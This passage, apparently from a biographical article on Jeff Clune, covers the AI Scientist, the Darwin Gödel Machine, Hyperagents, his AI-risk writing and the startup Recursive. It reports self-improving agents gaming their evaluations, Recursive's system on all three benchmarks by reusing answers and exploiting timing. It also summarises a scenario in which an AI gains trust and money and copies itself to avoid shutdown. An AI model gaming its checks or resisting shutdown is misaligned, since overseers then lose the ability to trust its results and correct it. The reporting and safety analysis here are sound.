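Human peer review was the more demanding test. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on interesting negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the team's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew all three, as it had decided beforehand.

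The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The researchers reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The successful paper's finding was also modest. The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), which appears to be a reprint of Nature's editorial, calls the finding "unusually underwhelming" and says the editors were interested in how the work was done.

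People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which papers to submit. Lu and colleagues reply that nobody edited the papers, and that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair answer to the charge that people helped write the papers, but it leaves open how often the system produces one this good. The success rate of one in three is probably too high an estimate, because people selected the three.

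The authors list other weaknesses, including naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations. They expected better models to fix many of these. Clune put this more bluntly in his slides: "This is the worst it will ever be". The authors found that papers written with newer models scored higher, but the scores came from the Automated Reviewer, so they are weaker evidence than human reviews would be.

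Systems like this could also flood peer review with papers, inflate researchers' records, use other people's ideas without credit or run dangerous experiments. The team responded by getting ethics approval, withdrawing its papers and calling for rules on disclosing AI-generated research. These steps made its own experiment more responsible, but the code is public and others can use it without the same care.

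The system that Nature described used models from 2024 and 2025. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents could do the engineering for some research projects without human help, but there was still little evidence on how well agents handled open-ended research questions from start to finish. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) quotes Clune on the next step he has in mind, communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries.

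### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI Scientist studies machine learning but does not use its findings to improve itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible. For example, giving a program an extra tool may make it perform better or worse, and the only way to find out is to try.

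*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Clune and Robert Lange of Sakana AI were senior authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and a surrounding program that contains the instructions, the tools and the order of work. The system changes only the program.

The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. From there the process goes like this:

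1. The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, as do those with few "children", but every agent has some chance.
2. A model examines the records of the agent's attempts at coding tasks and suggests a new feature. The agent then adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
3. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 or more.
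4. A child that works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The process then starts again.

To pick agents, the system roughly divides each one's score by its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has four children would rate 40/4 = 10, while one that solves 30% and has one child would rate 30. The weaker agent gets more chances because the system has explored fewer of its possibilities. As in MAP-Elites, a mediocre design may lead to a much better one.

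After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts at a task and choose the best, and to consider what they had already tried. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but not as good as the best commercial ones.

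The full system beat two controls that help to explain its gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so its descendants' improvements never helped to produce the next generation, and progress soon levelled off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The score dropped twice in the best agent's ancestry, at rounds 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded those versions.

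The changes also worked with other models, so it is unlikely that they suited only the original one. When the researchers replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

It is less clear how far such a process can go. The system could not change how it maintained its archive or picked agents from it, and it did not retrain the foundation model, whose abilities limited what any agent could do. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers also assumed that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself. This is plausible, since both involve editing code, but fixing a known bug is different from deciding what to improve next.

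The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and human supervision. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system sometimes cheated on its evaluations, and that the team could detect this because the archive recorded every change.

The benchmark scores are now mainly of historical interest, because by December 2026 leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Research on the method has continued. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

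Clune's own follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine is *Hyperagents* (2026), written with Zhang and six others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's task was coding, so getting better at it also helped the system improve itself. This does not hold for a task such as writing poetry, where getting better does not make an agent better at rewriting its code. A hyperagent therefore combines a part that does the task and a part that produces improved versions in one program, and it can edit both. The aim is for the system to improve at any task a computer can do, and to get better at improving. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later paper on automated algorithm design, credits Hyperagents and a similar system, Gödel Agent, with gains across different domains.

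## Work on AI risk and the founding of Recursive, 2019–2026

Clune's 2019 paper proposing AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) has a section on why they might be dangerous. He has since returned to the subject repeatedly in research papers, in advice to governments and, from 2026, as a co-founder of Recursive.

### The dangers of AI-GAs

Clune's largest concern was that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a "runaway process" that leads to an intelligence superior to our own. He thought an AI-GA might do little of interest until somebody added the last missing ingredient, and then improve rapidly without any extra computing power, whereas many researchers expected AI to progress slowly and predictably. In his view, a scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find that it had created sentient life. He considered this unlikely soon and expected to see signs of progress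 first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

He also expected people to have less control over the AI's values. Engineers who build a system piece by piece have some idea of what each piece does, while an AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box. If a researcher copied the brutal competition of life on Earth, the AI might become violent or deceitful because those traits helped it survive in the simulation. Clune worried that some people would use such competition anyway if they thought it was the fastest route.

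It is easy to reward the wrong thing by accident. Clune and Joel Lehman had led *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, a collection of anecdotes about such mistakes, which the International Society for Artificial Life later named its outstanding paper of 2020. In one anecdote, virtual creatures selected for speed grew very tall and simply fell over.

Clune was also concerned about suffering. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and he thought complex artificial agents might one day feel pain too. He asked whether researchers should ban algorithms that create such suffering, but did not answer the question. He wrote that raising these ideas was risky for his career, and compared them to a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid, which people would be foolish not to discuss.

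Some people he respected thought he should not publicise the approach. Clune replied that technology generally does more good than harm, though this one might be an exception, and that society could prepare better if it knew about the risks. He also found it hard to imagine people not taking the fastest path to AI.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examined why open-ended algorithms are hard to control. Much of AI safety research assumes that a system pursues a goal people have given it, so the problem is to specify the right goal. In an open-ended system, three things can come apart:

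1. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, for example a general AI that helps people and harms nobody.
2. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy directly. In an open-ended search, the incentives are more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.
3. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves want.

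The paper uses human evolution as an example, treating it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to intelligence. Humans evolved to want food and sex because these desires helped their ancestors reproduce. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control lets people have sex without reproducing.

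Safety researchers would normally treat such a gap as a failure. In their standard warning, a superintelligence told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet because it never questions its goal. But Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including love and justice, comes from people's ability to go beyond what evolution rewarded. It may therefore be desirable for an AI to outgrow its original incentives, although an AI that can do this might abandon good goals as well as bad ones.

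Tighter control also limits discovery. The paper compares a society where scientists study anything and share everything with one where a central agency decides what they work on. The first would discover more, including more weapons, and nobody knows how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk. Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

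The paper proposes testing these questions in simple systems before the stakes are high. One experiment would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different chance events. The further apart the copies end up, the harder such systems are to predict. Another experiment would use MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best design of each kind. The researcher would specify wanted and forbidden kinds, then try to get good designs of the wanted kinds without ever producing a good design of a forbidden kind.

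Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations because there was little evidence. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which builds on their argument, adds that constraints may stop working as a system changes, so people would have to keep updating them.

### Timelines and the *Science* paper

In December 2022 Clune estimated a 30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. In an interview the following March, he kept the figure but said he might now be a little more aggressive. He defined AGI as AI doing half of the work that people were paid for in 2023. He stressed that the date depends on the definition, and that AI that beats people at everything they do would take longer. He also said that everyone in the field should take something like a Hippocratic oath.

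Later in 2023 Clune co-wrote a much more prominent warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2023), which described how people might irreversibly lose control of AI. His 24 co-authors included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

The rewards used in training rarely capture exactly what people want, so a system may learn to pursue something else. If it is capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world to avoid being shut down. People might also hand over control voluntarily. A company that pays staff to check its AI's decisions may lose out to a competitor that doesn't, and governments and armies face the same pressure. Yet by the authors' estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

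Their main demands were:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Developers of the most powerful systems should have to show, with evidence, that their plans keep the risks acceptably low. Such an argument is called a safety case, and it puts the burden of proof on the company.
- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Outside auditors should have access from the start of development.
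- Until regulation is complete, major AI companies should make "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a system turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

The authors wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones, so that people who disagreed about the speed of progress could still agree on the policy. They did not know whether technical research could solve the safety problems in time.

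### Advisory work and LawZero

In 2023 Clune was invited to a private conversation with Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, on how best to regulate AI. That year he also gave feedback on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and on the Canadian government's plans for AI safety regulation.

In 2024 Bengio and a Canadian deputy minister invited Clune to join the Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, which advises the government on AI risks and regulation. Clune's CV lists his service as beginning in 2025 and continuing. He chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee in 2024–2025, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gave him computing resources worth 423,101 Canadian dollars for safety research. In 2025 he co-authored the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research.

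From 2025 to 2026 he was also a scientific advisor to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design, particularly systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

### Recursive

In January 2026 Clune and seven others founded Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026) names the other co-founders as Yuandong Tian, Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong and Tim Shi. Clune already knew some of them through research. He and Dosovitskiy published together in 2016 on what neurons in neural networks respond to, and he and Rocktäschel had both worked on Genie 2 at DeepMind.

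The company wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by having AI improve itself. In its launch statement, quoted in Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*, it proposed to do this through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to start with AI research and then move to other sciences. This is close to Clune's 2019 proposal, now with a large budget. According to The Next Web, the first goal is a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors" (presumably people with doctorates) that would automate AI research.

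Recursive launched publicly on 13 May 2026, with $650 million from investors at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, and the venture firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. The company then had fewer than 30 employees and no product. On 28 July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive will run its research system on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, under a multi-year agreement worth $410 million, nearly two-thirds of the amount Recursive had raised in May.

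By then the company had published its first results. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports records on three benchmarks:

- NanoChat Autoresearch asks for the best small language model that a small computing budget can train. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Recursive's system reduced it from 0.9372 to 0.9109, or alternatively reached the old result 1.3 times as fast.
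- NanoGPT Speedrun asks for the fastest way to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The time fell from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- SOL-ExecBench asks for faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics chips. The system scored 0.754 on average, which closed 18% of the remaining gap to the best possible score.

Socher said the system had outperformed "years of human optimization". The speedrun gain was under 3%, but people had been competing for that record for two years, so the easy improvements were probably gone. It is less certain that such tricks matter for large models. Prime Intellect, another AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts at a related speedrun with 18 models. It was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or be useful in real training. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the research system itself gets better from one round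 to the next, which is Recursive's aim.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system tried to cheat, and according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, it did so on all three benchmarks. Some of the chip programs reused earlier answers instead of computing them again, or exploited the way the benchmark measured time. Recursive responded with increasingly strict automatic checks, which it keeps improving with help from AI and people. It also released material from the runs for others to inspect.

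### The dispute over building self-improving AI

After co-founding the company, Clune explained his decision in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He told people who worry about AI safety, "I am one of you", and wrote that he had thought about the question for over a decade and had lost sleep over it many times.

His first reason is that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide everyone with an almost free personal education and supply what people need without further damage to the planet. He expects massive disruption along the way and thinks society will have to rethink how it distributes resources. He gives no probability for either the benefits or a catastrophe, so his comparison is hard to check.

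He also repeats his 2019 argument that someone will build this technology anyway. Because of that, he writes, "I feel compelled to try to make it go as well as possible". This is a good reason to work on safety, but a weaker reason to start a company that builds the technology. A well-funded newcomer may bring self-improving AI closer, and the *Science* paper named competition as a reason that companies cut corners. Clune answers that people who care about safety should be among the builders, but this helps only if they build it differently from everyone else.

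His third reason is that self-improving AI can help with safety. Clune points to methods that he and others at Recursive have worked on. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, uses a quality-diversity algorithm to collect many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. In another, Automated Capability Discovery, one model invents tasks to find out what a second model can and cannot do. Such tools can find problems that people would miss. But Bengio, Clune and their colleagues had warned that tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities, even though they can reveal them.

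Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and will expand this work as the technology becomes more powerful. According to Amazon's announcement, Recursive's AI runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself". These commitments are general. Clune's essay does not name an ability that would make Recursive pause, an outside auditor or a share of the budget for safety, although the *Science* paper had called for all three. The paper directed some of these demands at major companies, and Recursive was still small. The checks against cheating are more concrete, but they were designed to prevent false benchmark results, which is a much easier problem than controlling a superintelligence.

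Some critics of the field worry mainly that self-improvement will work, others that it won't. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a milder view in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). He says developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He said experiments in having AI train and improve new AI had produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. Each round of improvement might also yield less than the one before.

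Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions the evidence for a speed-up. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic had withheld the most useful evidence from publication. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

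Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are getting dangerously close to AI that improves itself without people. AI works much faster than people, so research accelerates as AI does more of it. He told the Associated Press, in the article that Fortune carried, that pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He was talking about the field in general, but his objection applies to what Recursive wants to build. *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, an interview with Socher, describes the goal as a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself "without human involvement". People supervised the Darwin Gödel Machine when Clune and his colleagues tested it. Clune does not explain in his essay how much of that supervision Recursive intends to keep.
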